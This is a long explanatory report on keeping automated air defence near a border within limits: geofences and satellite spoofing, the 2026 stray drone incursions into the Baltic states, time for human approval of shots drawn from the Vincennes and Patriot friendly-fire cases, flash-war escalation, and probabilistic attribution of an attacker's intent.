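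The software has to recalculate the meeting point throughout the chase, because the drone may speed up after the initial check, and call off the chase as soon as that point moves past the margin. If the drone speeds up to 60 metres per second, the gap closes at only 20 metres per second, so the chase takes 100 seconds and covers 8 km. The interceptor should then have been 9.2 km from the border when it began.

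A city on the border leaves no room for a margin between interceptors and the border. On 1 September 2026, Estonian forces detected about a dozen drones near the border during a Ukrainian attack on western Russia. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) reported that one flew toward the border city of Narva and turned back before entering Estonia. An interceptor launched at it from Narva would have started closer to the border than its margin allowed.

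### Jamming and spoofing

A satellite receiver calculates its position by comparing how long signals take to arrive from several satellites about 20,000 km up, and these signals are faint when they reach the ground. WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) explains the two ways to interfere with them. Jamming drowns them out with a strong transmission on the same frequencies, so the receiver cannot fix its position. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver calculates a false position.

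Jamming is easier to handle than spoofing, because the receiver reports that it has no position and the software can switch to a fallback. During spoofing, the geofence keeps working but checks a false position. Suppose a false signal makes the interceptor appear 3 km further inside its own border than it really is. When the software calculates that the interceptor is 890 m from the border and orders the turn, it is actually 2.1 km inside the neighbour's territory. No fixed margin solves this, because whoever sends the signal chooses the size of the error.

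The usual defence is to compare the satellite position with inertial sensors or a camera that recognises the ground. This easily catches a sudden jump of 3 km, but a slow pull is much harder to detect. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) warns that stealthy spoofing can mimic natural drift and escape monitors that react only above a set threshold. If the interceptor's inertial estimate can drift by 5 metres per second, the software has to tolerate a mismatch that grows at that rate, so a false signal that shifts the position by 4 metres per second would pass. That shift adds up to about 270 m over the 67-second chase, which the larger margin covers, but it reaches 4.8 km over a 20-minute patrol. Near a border, launching interceptors from the ground against a particular track is therefore safer than having them circle in wait.

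Sending several interceptors together helps against false satellite signals only if at least some of them have an independent reference to fixed points in the world. Drones in a group can check their satellite positions against each other, but *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) shows that this check misses a false shift applied equally to all of them, because their relative positions stay the same. When a trusted subset of the drones had an independent reference, the paper's method cut an error of about 10 m to 0.39 m, even for drones without one.

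The power station already has a fixed reference in its radar, which stands at a surveyed point and measures an interceptor's position without satellites. If that position differs from the one given by the interceptor's receiver, the system should use the radar's measurement. This requires a working radio link, and the radar must be able to detect the interceptor, which isn't guaranteed at low height. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 m only intermittently, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

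Encrypted authentication of the satellite signals would also help. The survey lists it as a defence against all types of spoofing, though civilian users have limited access to it. It does not protect against jamming.

### The drones that strayed in 2026

In 2026, Ukrainian attack drones bound for targets in Russia repeatedly ended up over Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, which had rarely happened before. *Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, dates the first case in Estonia to August 2025.

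In March, Ukraine was striking Primorsk and Ust-Luga, two Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) describes three drone incidents within about 48 hours. One drone crashed in the Varėna district of Lithuania after flying over Belarus. Early on 25 March, another exploded in the Krāslava region of Latvia, roughly ten minutes after radar detected it. About an hour later, a third entered from Russia and hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga. Nobody was hurt, and the station's output was unaffected. The commander of the Estonian forces was fairly confident that the drone carried explosives.

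Two drones crashed near Kouvola in Finland on 29 March. Finnish authorities confirmed that at least one of the drones that came down in the country that month was Ukrainian, and Kyiv apologised, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*.

On 7 May three drones crossed from Russia into Latvia. One exploded at an oil depot 40 km from the border and damaged empty tanks, one crashed in a field, and one flew out again. The Latvian government collapsed within days. The incursions continued into the winter. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states on the night before 11 November and that NATO scrambled jets.

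Estonia has published the fullest count. Its defence minister, Martin Herem, said that by early December drones had entered the country 39 times, on 12 separate days, and six had fallen there, Daily Baltic reported. Most stayed for only a few minutes. Herem said Ukraine had used thousands of drones against targets in Russia near Estonia over the same period, which means at most about 2 percent of them strayed into the country.

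Interference may not have caused every case. Herem also lists human and technical errors in setting routes. Some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, and a small navigation error grows over that distance. Ukraine's foreign minister said investigations had proved that Russia deliberately diverted the drones that reached Latvia in May. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* notes that most reports point to spoofing, but that some doubt remains about whether Russia meant to send the drones there or was only protecting its ports.

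These were attack drones on long one-way flights, not interceptors, and nothing public indicates that they carried a geofence around the Baltic states. The 2 percent therefore doesn't tell us how often a border battery's interceptors would stray. An interceptor flies for a couple of minutes from a known starting point, tracked by its own side's radar, and has much less time to go wrong. There is also little record of real interceptors, because fighter jets made all the recent interceptions on NATO's eastern flank that The Kyiv Independent reviewed in the summer.

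The incidents do show that a vehicle that relies on satellite positioning can carry explosives into a country where nobody sent it, and that even its owner may be unable to establish why afterwards. An interceptor with a perfect geofence has the same weakness if it relies on a single satellite receiver for its position.

### When the interceptor loses its position

Somebody has to decide before take-off what the interceptor does if its position becomes unreliable. Civil autopilots offer a menu. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, lists warning, holding, returning, landing and terminating as possible responses to a geofence breach, along with doing nothing. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, for a rival system, includes loss of satellite navigation and loss of the ground link among the events that can trigger a failsafe.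 An armed interceptor near a border has roughly these choices:

| Fallback | When it works | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone still has a usable heading or position | If spoofed, it may fly toward the border |
| Land | It is clearly over home territory | Leaves explosives in a field, or hands the drone to the neighbour |
| Self-destruct | The ground below is empty | Drops fragments on whatever is there; nobody can reverse it |
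| Continue | It can see the target with its own sensor | May follow the target across the border, or hit the wrong thing |

Returning is usually the safest option, provided the drone does not navigate by the bad position. Suppose a false signal shifts the interceptor's calculated position 15 km away from the border. The software steers until the calculated position matches the station, but the drone is actually 15 km from the station in the direction of the border, which puts it 3 km inside the neighbour's territory. It is safer for the drone to ignore the satellites and follow a compass heading away from the border. It may miss its landing site, but it will come down on the home side.

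Holding, or circling on the spot, has a similar problem. A drone that circles without reliable position data drifts with the wind, and a 15 m/s wind carries it 900 m a minute.

Self-destruction is the surest way to prevent a long stray flight, and it is the right last resort at the terminate line, which is about 500 m inside the border for an interceptor flying at 200 m. It is a bad response to jamming alone. If every interceptor blew itself up as soon as it lost satellite navigation, an attacker could use a jammer to destroy the interceptors and then send in the drones. The losses would also be expensive, since each of the American Surveyor interceptors that Poland has received costs around $15,000.

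Continuing defends the station best, because an interceptor that has the target in its camera doesn't need satellites to hit it. But the target in its camera may not be the one it was sent to hit. Just Security mentions a plausible conjecture about the Latvian oil depot, that jamming may have forced the drone to rely on onboard AI, which mistook the depot for a similar-looking Russian one.

So the fallback should depend on how much room is left. An interceptor flying outward at 80 metres per second, with a position estimate that drifts by 5 metres per second, uses up 85 m of room every second. If jamming starts when it is 3 km from the border, it has 2,110 m left before the 890 m margin, so it can continue the attack for about 25 seconds before it has to turn onto the homeward heading. If it keeps going outward anyway, a separate unit like Safeguard's should shut it down at the terminate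 line. An interceptor that loses its position close to the station can carry on, since even several minutes of drift would not bring it near the border.

Spoofing that the software fails to detect triggers none of this, which is the main reason to have the radar check as well.

### Missiles that nobody can recall

For a missile, the battery has to apply the border limit before launch. The calculation no longer includes reaction delay and turning radius, and depends instead on the furthest point at which the missile or its wreckage could come down. The position error comes mainly from the battery's radar. If the radar is misaligned by one degree, the measured position of a point 12 km away is off by about 210 m.

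Suppose an interceptor averages 600 metres per second and its wreckage can scatter 2 km (both figures are invented). The battery fires when a cruise missile crosses the border, 12 km away. The two close at 840 metres per second and meet after 14.3 seconds, 8.6 km from the battery. That is 3.4 km inside the border, so the debris should land on the defender's side.

A miss is the harder case. The missile that killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów in 2022 had probably missed its target. If the battery's missile could fly for 30 seconds, it would travel 18 km and come down 6 km inside the neighbouring country. Many air-defence missiles destroy themselves after a miss. If the battery can set the time limit for this before launch, 16 seconds would keep the missile and its wreckage on the right side of the border, because the missile would get no further than 9.6 km from the station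 and the wreckage no further than 11.6 km. The same limit also works if the target turns back after launch and the missile follows it.

If the crew cannot set the timer, the software should assume the missile will fly its full 30 seconds. It would then have to block nearly every shot at an attacker coming from the border, including shots near the station that the rules are supposed to protect. The government would have to buy a different missile, accept the risk, or move the launcher. A launcher close to the border could wait for the attacker to pass and fire after it, away from the neighbour. A miss would then land on the defender's own territory, where people may live.

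## Fitting human approval into the time available

A geofence or range limit controls where a shot lands but does not identify the target. A person can check whether the target is an attack drone or a hobby pilot's aircraft only if there is time.

### The time budget

To find out how much time people have, work backwards from the place where the defenders want to hit the attacker:

1. Calculate when the attacker will reach that place.
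2. Subtract the interceptor's flight time, which gives the latest launch time.
3. Subtract the time the system needs to track and identify the target.

In the worked example, an interceptor must launch within 380 seconds of detection to hit the attack drone 8 km from the power station and 4 km inside the border. If tracking and identification take 30 seconds, people have 350 seconds, or nearly six minutes, to approve the launch. If the interceptor misses, another can launch as late as 575 seconds after detection and still hit the drone 2 km from the station.

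The cruise missile reaches the station 133 seconds after the radar detects it, or 50 seconds if the radar first detects it at the border. The battery's interceptor averages 600 metres per second. If the crew want time for two shots, need 10 seconds to see a miss and fire again, and must hit the cruise missile at least 2 km from the station, they have to fire the first shot within about 20 seconds of the border crossing and the second within 38.

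| | Drone detected 20 km beyond the border | Missile detected 20 km beyond the border | Missile first detected at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the station | 640 s | 133 s | 50 s |
| Latest launch | 380 s | 103 s | 20 s |
| Tracking and identification (assumed) | 30 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for people | 350 s | 93 s | 10 s |

A duty officer takes from tens of seconds to a few minutes to respond, which is fast enough to approve each shot at a single drone. If a missile is detected early, the officer must already be at the desk with the line open to approve a shot in time. If a missile is first detected at the border, only the operator has time to act.

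These figures are for one attacker. If ten missiles arrive together and one person has to consider each of them, that person has about nine seconds per missile instead of 93. So the station needs pre-delegation against missiles but not against a few slow drones.

### What retaliation loses by waiting

Interception has a deadline, but retaliation can usually wait for a government decision. For example, from April 1988, American captains in the Persian Gulf could fire on Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships, according to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018). They could not retaliate for an attack that was already over.

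The strongest exception is a launcher that is about to fire again. Suppose one stands 20 km beyond the border and fires a cruise missile every six minutes. A strike missile flying at 240 metres per second needs 133 seconds to reach it, so it must be launched within 227 seconds of the last cruise missile to prevent the next. That is enough time for a minister on standby to approve it, but not for a cabinet meeting or a call to allies.

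If approval comes after the deadline, the defences have to stop one more missile. If they stop 80 percent, each six minutes of delay carries a one-in-five chance of a hit on the station. This risk is high enough to justify preparing the strike in advance and keeping a minister on the line, but it doesn't justify an automatic strike, because a person can decide in under four minutes. If the launcher fired every two minutes, even an instant automatic strike would arrive too late to prevent the next launch.

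A harder case is a launcher that has not fired yet but could do great damage with one missile. Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles were an example. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Iran could launch one at a few minutes' notice and that its flight would last only seconds. Waiting for the launch could therefore mean losing the ship.

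But an air-defence radar can't detect a missile that is still on its launcher. The warning would have to come from an aircraft, a satellite or an agent, and someone would normally have to interpret it. That person can call a minister. Crowe himself preferred better interception. The Navy had sent the *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, to the Gulf, and he strongly endorsed keeping one there as long as the Silkworm was a likely threat.

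### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, an Iranian patrol boat fired a short burst ahead of the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. The ship's captain, William Rogers, turned toward the boats at full speed and entered Iranian territorial waters, which standing orders forbade. He asked his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, for permission to open fire. Less was the right person to ask, but Cox recounts that he gave permission without knowing where the ship was.

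Four minutes after the shooting began, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew of the *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to help the boats. They fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between radar detection and the missiles' impact. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, while he was also fighting the boats and one of his ship's guns was jammed. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than one minute to decide. Less's headquarters agreed to the shot on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but had no time to verify the report that it was an F-14.

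Aegis had tracked the airliner accurately. It showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian identification signal. The crew went wrong in several ways:

- An operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. His equipment kept listening at the airport unless he moved its range setting by hand.
- A petty officer repeatedly reported, eventually by shouting, that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising Rogers passed this on without looking at the display in front of him, which showed it climbing.
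- Another officer called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement, and the engagement went on.

The investigators never fully explained the reports of a descent. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that do not fit. According to Cox, the computers had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got accurate information about that jet instead of the airliner. Both explanations could be true. If Cox is right, the automation deserves more blame than it received in the official verdict, which called its performance excellent.

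According to that verdict, Rogers also might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. This weakens the common assumption that a person is always the safeguard against the machine. It does not show that the airliner would have survived if Aegis had been in an automatic mode, because the system could not identify aircraft types and the crew had already labelled this one hostile.

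The aftermath is a good argument for delaying retaliation, because a government that retaliated within the hour would have been responding to an attack that never happened. Thirty-three minutes after the missile launch, Less's command confirmed the destruction of an Iranian F-14. Later that day it still reported a "probable" F-14, but noted that an airliner was overdue at Dubai. Crowe's first public account said the aircraft was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside its air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

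### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot crews trusted the computer too much and shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

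The crew also had very little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Cove, an Australian Army site, points out that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's identification equipment was working. If the crew had known that, they would have been more likely to override the computer.

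The Patriot crew obeyed their rules of engagement, but the British inquiry listed those rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from shooting down a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

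John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, blames the institution more than the crews. The Army had trained them to believe the system was reliable, and had reduced their training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight.

Automation had also worked against missiles, as the Army intended. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But there were also 41,000 allied flights. The board thought a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended more operator control.

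After a Patriot battery shot down an F-18, the Air Force imposed a stricter rule that barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so in Hawley's judgement the rule made Patriot effectively unusable. Fortunately, no more missiles came.

### A supervisor with ten seconds

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it. Training can reduce it, but a supervisor with only a few seconds also has little time to check the answer independently. Suppose the operator at the power station has ten seconds to stop a shot. Reading the label on the screen, deciding and pressing a button take perhaps five. That leaves five seconds to glance at one more fact, which probably comes from the same radar as the label.

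In the earlier example, the system on a quiet border raised twelve alarms a month, ten of them false. If the operator never objects, the system fires ten wrong shots a month, and if the operator always objects, both attackers get through. To do better, the operator needs information the system has not already used, such as a flight plan or an answer from an airfield, and getting it takes longer than ten seconds.

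Keeping crews attentive is another difficulty. An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replied that it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from people who monitor automated systems. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in Hawley's experience officials have treated the requirement as met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

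He still supports automatic modes against mass missile attacks, which can overwhelm operators who insist on checking everything. His conditions are that crews learn from hard cases when to doubt the system, and that the Army keeps them in the job long enough to become good at it, which is expensive and easy to neglect in peacetime.

Better displays are a less expensive way to help a crew decide in time. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended adding a symbol to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A crew can also assign one member to look for evidence that the target is harmless.

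In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected safely. The jets had appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy afterwards spent $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system. U.S. Fleet Forces Command also blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough.

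The loss of three American F-15s to Kuwaiti fire in March 2026 is weaker evidence. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) says that most people suspected a Patriot battery, but also cites anonymous sources who blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If those sources were right, the incident was not a failure of automated air defence.

### When both sides automate

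Each of these cases involved one automated system. When two face each other, each may treat the other's defensive move as an attack and respond before anyone on either side can intervene. Writers call the result a "flash war".

Suppose the neighbour also has an automatic battery, 5 km behind its side of the border, which fires at any armed drone that comes within 5 km of the line. Suppose too that both sides allow automatic fire at any launcher that has just fired across the border. The sequence could run like this:

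1. The power station launches an interceptor at an attack drone. After 88 seconds it has flown 7 km and is 5 km from the border, still over home territory.
2. The neighbour's battery fires at it.
3. Ten seconds later, the station's system has classified the neighbour's missile as an attack and fires at the launcher, 17 km away.
4. The neighbour's system detects that missile and fires at the station's battery.
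5. About 126 seconds after the interceptor took off, the station's missile hits the neighbour's launcher. Another missile is already on its way to the station.

Both systems have followed their rules without either government making a decision. The power station's rules would break the chain at step 3, because they require government approval before the system fires at the ground. The station might lose an interceptor, but restraint by one side is enough to stop the two systems from firing on each other's launchers.

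The comparison with the stock market comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another, and soon recovered most of the loss. A five-second halt in trading of a major futures contract helped stop the fall. Exchanges also use circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount.

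The comparison with automated trading shows how programs that each follow a sensible rule can produce a result nobody wanted, but it is a poor guide to remedies. An exchange can halt every trader at once and cancel some mistaken trades. A missile strike can't be reversed, and nobody can halt two hostile batteries at once. If only one pauses, the other can attack without facing return fire.

Weapons are much slower than trading programs. Missiles take seconds or minutes to arrive, batteries run out of ammunition, and officers can notice that something is wrong. The danger of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people can intervene, is therefore greater in cyber defence, where programs can exchange many moves in a second. No documented war has started this way. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* presents flash wars as a claim in the literature, and criticises that literature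 for paying more attention to risk than to the bargaining advantages AI might bring.

### RAND's wargame

Some experimental evidence comes from a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research institute RAND. The game simulated a conventional conflict in which the forces included AI and autonomous systems. Human players chose how much autonomy to give their systems, and could speed up their forces by taking people out of the decisions.

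The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This result supports the idea behind a flash war but does not show how likely one is. It came from a single exploratory game with no lives at stake, and it depended partly on how the designers expected such systems to behave.

Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment, much as a government might put troops on alert. At the power station, a minister might announce that the battery was now in automatic mode, hoping to make the neighbour more careful. But automatic mode would also remove the human check on each shot when a mistake would do most harm. Without an announcement, the neighbour probably couldn't see the setting, and the signal would fail.

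RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those of de-escalation. A neighbour might turn its aircraft back or switch off a radar to show it wanted to stop. An officer could understand that at once, but the battery would respond only if someone had written a rule for it.

### Pauses, range limits and earlier warning

A pause after a set number of shots is the nearest equivalent of a circuit breaker. Suppose the battery stops after six shots and waits up to 60 seconds for the commander to let it continue. A drone flies 3 km in that time, which usually still leaves the defenders enough time to respond. A cruise missile flies 14.4 km, more than the distance from the border to the station. An attacker who learned the number could send six cheap drones to trigger the pause and then launch the missile.

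So a fixed pause suits shots at slow drones and at anything beyond the border, but not the last defence against missiles. Against missiles, the system could pause only when a single radar has detected the target, since interference is less likely to create the same false track on two separate radars. Skipping the pause would therefore require a second radar that covers the same low-flying targets.

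Designers have to handle the end of a pause carefully. In 2003, one order both prepared the standby launchers and allowed them to fire. The software should require separate commands for preparing launchers and for allowing them to fire, and should warn whoever gives the order to prepare if permission to fire is already in force.

Limiting the range of automatic fire reduces mistakes without stopping the defence. The power station's automatic mode allows hits only within 8 km, while its radar detects targets out to 32 km. If harmless aircraft cross the area in random straight lines, about a quarter of those that enter the larger circle also enter the smaller one, so the ten false alarms a month would fall to two or three. The limit also keeps automatic missiles away from the neighbour's launchers, which removes one cause of escalation.

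The drawback is lost time. A cruise missile crosses those 8 km in 33 seconds, which leaves time for two shots but probably not three. Rogers faced the same trade-off on the *Vincennes*. Waiting would have given him more information about the aircraft, but it would soon have been too close for his missiles to hit.

Earlier warning is the best of these remedies because it gives people more time without weakening the defence. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds 20 seconds of warning for the drone but only about four for the missile. The defenders have to detect the missile 29 km further out to give the duty officer two more minutes.

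A bigger radar on the ground may not give more warning, because the curve of the earth hides low targets. An antenna 10 m above the ground can detect a missile flying at 20 m only within about 31 km. From an aircraft at 3,000 m, the limit is about 244 km, a distance the missile takes 17 minutes to cover. Keeping a radar aircraft in the air all day is expensive. A neighbouring state could share its radar data instead, but the battery would then depend on that state's equipment and goodwill.

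Extra minutes help only if someone uses them to find out something new. The crew of the *Vincennes* sent Flight 655 ten warnings on military and international distress frequencies, but never called on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilot was using for much of the flight.

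## Responding when the attacker is uncertain

Defenders need only identify a drone as a threat to shoot it down. If an uncrewed aircraft is about to hit a power station, they may destroy it whether a hostile government aimed it, a friendly one lost control of it or jamming sent it off course. NATO's Baltic mission applies the same rule, and its jets have shot down stray drones belonging to Ukraine, a friendly country.

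Retaliation also requires attribution, which means establishing who launched the weapon, who steered it, and whether anyone meant it to go where it went. Some of these questions can take much longer to answer than others. After the three Kh-101s came down in Poland in November 2026, prosecutors took only two days to identify them and trace their production to a plant in Dubna, near Moscow, in the last quarter of 2026, as Defence24's *Not drones. Three Kh-101 missiles struck Poland* reported. But these findings covered only the missiles' type and origin, as IBTimes UK's *Russia Sends Three Kh-101 Cruise Missiles Into Polish Airspace* (2026) pointed out, and left open whether anyone had sent them into Poland on purpose. At one site, investigators recovered control components that might eventually show the programmed route.

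### Przewodów, 2022

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain-drying facility in the Polish village of Przewodów, about 6 km from the Ukrainian border, and killed two workers.

Russia was the immediate suspect. The original Associated Press (AP) story, reprinted in UNF Spinnaker's *AP source* (2022), cited an unnamed senior American intelligence official who said Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, and a second person who confirmed that "apparent Russian missiles" had struck. Ukraine also blamed Russia. Russia denied it, but the denial was weak evidence because Russia would probably have denied a real attack too.

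Polish officials said the missile was Russian-made. Ukraine's air defences also used Russian-made missiles, so this was weak evidence of whether Russia or Ukraine had fired it.

By the next day, three American officials had contradicted the first source, and President Biden had called a Russian launch unlikely. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, said at a press conference on 16 November that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably caused the explosion and that nothing indicated a deliberate attack, according to NATO's transcript. The Polish prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, said the missile had fallen "without any intention of either party", Saudi Gazette reported. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian. A day later he said he did not know exactly what had happened, according to OSW.

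The Polish investigation took another ten months. In September 2023 the justice minister said it had "categorically" established that Ukraine launched the missile, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil* (2023). Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish investigators say Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Przewodów* (2023) reports that the missile was an S-300 with a maximum range of 90 km, which was part of the reason experts ruled out Russia and Belarus, the latter 150 km away. Polish media alleged that a lack of Ukrainian cooperation had delayed the investigation. This is a general problem with attribution, because the suspected state often holds the best evidence.

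An automatic response on the first night would have been a disaster. A system that relied on the missile's make and the first intelligence report would have struck Russia, a nuclear-armed state, for a missile it had not fired, while one that traced the flight path back to the launcher would have struck a Ukrainian air-defence crew during a Russian attack.

Automatic interception would have been acceptable and might have saved two lives. Stoltenberg said NATO's air defences look for the characteristics of an attack, which this missile lacked. But stray missiles can also kill people, so the criteria for interception should cover any uncrewed object about to land where people are. It is doubtful that any battery could have stopped this missile, because at 600 metres per second, the speed assumed for the power station's own missiles, it would have travelled 6 km in ten seconds.

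### From 20 percent to 69

Analysts can put rough numbers on their uncertainty about intent. Suppose they start with a 20 percent chance that a drone approaching the power station is a deliberate attack by the neighbour, and an 80 percent chance that it has strayed. The radar then shows it flying straight at the station. If 90 percent of deliberate attackers would do that, but only 10 percent of strays, this flight path is nine times as likely for a deliberate attacker as for a stray.

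Out of 100 such drones, 20 are deliberate attackers, and 18 of those fly straight at the station. The other 80 are strays, and 8 of those also fly straight at it. So 18 of the 26 drones on that path, or 69 percent, are deliberate attackers.

The same calculation is easier to extend using odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

1. The starting odds are 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25.
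2. The flight path multiplies them by 9, giving 2.25.
3. Odds of 2.25 correspond to a chance of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or 69 percent.
4. A 95 percent threshold means odds of 95 ÷ 5, or 19.
5. To get from 0.25 to 19, the evidence needs a combined ratio of 19 ÷ 0.25, or 76.

The flight path provides a factor of 9 towards that 76, so the analysts still need separate evidence that is about 8.4 times more likely if the attack is deliberate than if it is not.

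The result depends heavily on the starting chance:

| Starting chance of a deliberate attack | After the straight flight path | Combined ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 931 |
| 20% | 69% | 76 |
| 50% | 90% | 19 |

The starting probability comes from a judgement about the neighbour, not from radar, and sensible people disagree about that judgement. In November 2026, Donald Tusk and President Trump reached opposite views on whether Russia had meant to send the same three missiles. If a programmer stores the starting probability as a setting, they put a political judgement in a file that ministers may never read.

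Even a 95 percent threshold allows mistakes. If the evidence had reached exactly 95 percent for each of the roughly 40 incursions into Romania in early 2026, and Romania had struck back each time, about two of the strikes would have been mistakes.

### Evidence from one source counts once

Multiplying ratios works only if each clue adds something new. Suppose an interceptor's camera also shows the drone flying straight at the station. A program that counted this as a new clue would multiply 9 by 9 to get 81, which is above 76, and report a 95 percent chance of a deliberate attack. But the camera only confirmed the path that the radar already showed. That helps with identification, but the camera's ratio for attribution is 1, so the chance stays at 69 percent.

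Spoofing makes the error more dangerous, because one false signal can change a drone's path. The radar, the camera and the flight log in the wreckage may then all work correctly and agree perfectly while recording the result of that signal. Suppose a third party is steering half of the stray drones straight at the station. Then 55 percent of strays fly that path instead of 10 percent, and the ratio falls from 9 to 90 ÷ 55, or about 1.6. The chance of a deliberate attack by the neighbour is then only 29 percent.

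People also mistake repeated reports for independent confirmation. The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, a reprinted Washington Post article, describes how the AP's alert about Przewodów reached thousands of news outlets. Some, including Reuters, repeated it and cited the AP. Anyone counting headlines that evening would have found overwhelming agreement, but much of it rested on one official who was wrong. The AP's second person may have relied on the same early assessment.

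Before multiplying the weights of two clues, analysts should ask whether the same error or deception could have produced both. If it could, they should count only the stronger clue, unless they can work out how much the other adds. An intercepted launch order or a satellite picture of the launch site would be fairly independent of the flight path, although a determined forger could fake either.

### One state launches and another steers

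In 2026, Ukrainian drones bound for Russian targets ended up in the Baltic states, probably because Russia had diverted them. Lawyers at Just Security argue that Russia violated Baltic sovereignty if its jamming or spoofing sent the drones there, even by accident. Russia would be responsible even though the drones were Ukrainian, and it could not plead *force majeure* because its own conduct would have helped cause the problem.

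Intent matters more for the ban on using force "against" another state. Just Security reads "against" as requiring a purpose, so a genuine accident would not breach the ban. But a state that knew its jamming was likely to send armed drones into a neighboring state, and took no precautions, could be treated as if it had intended that result. This standard is sensible but would be hard to program, because it depends on what Russian commanders knew and what else they could have done.

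Even then, under the usual narrow reading of "armed attack", the incidents were too minor to qualify. The Baltic states may therefore shoot the drones down but not strike Russia. They may also take countermeasures, steps short of force that would normally be unlawful but are permitted to make an offender stop and repair the damage.

On 5 June 2026 a Ukrainian naval drone exploded near an oil terminal in the Romanian port of Constanța. Ukraine admitted that the drone was its own and blamed Russian jamming. Coca-Constantinescu thinks the law does not settle who is responsible in such a case. Just Security's argument covers the state that does the jamming, but a state that sends armed drones past a neighbour, knowing that its enemy jams them, also takes a foreseeable risk with that neighbour's safety. It seems fair to expect such a state to give warnings and pay compensation, though bombing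 it would not be justified.

At the power station, the radar could show the same track in all of these cases:

| What happened | Is force against the source justified? |
|---|---|
| The neighbour aimed the drone at the station | Possibly, if it is an armed attack and force is still needed to stop it |
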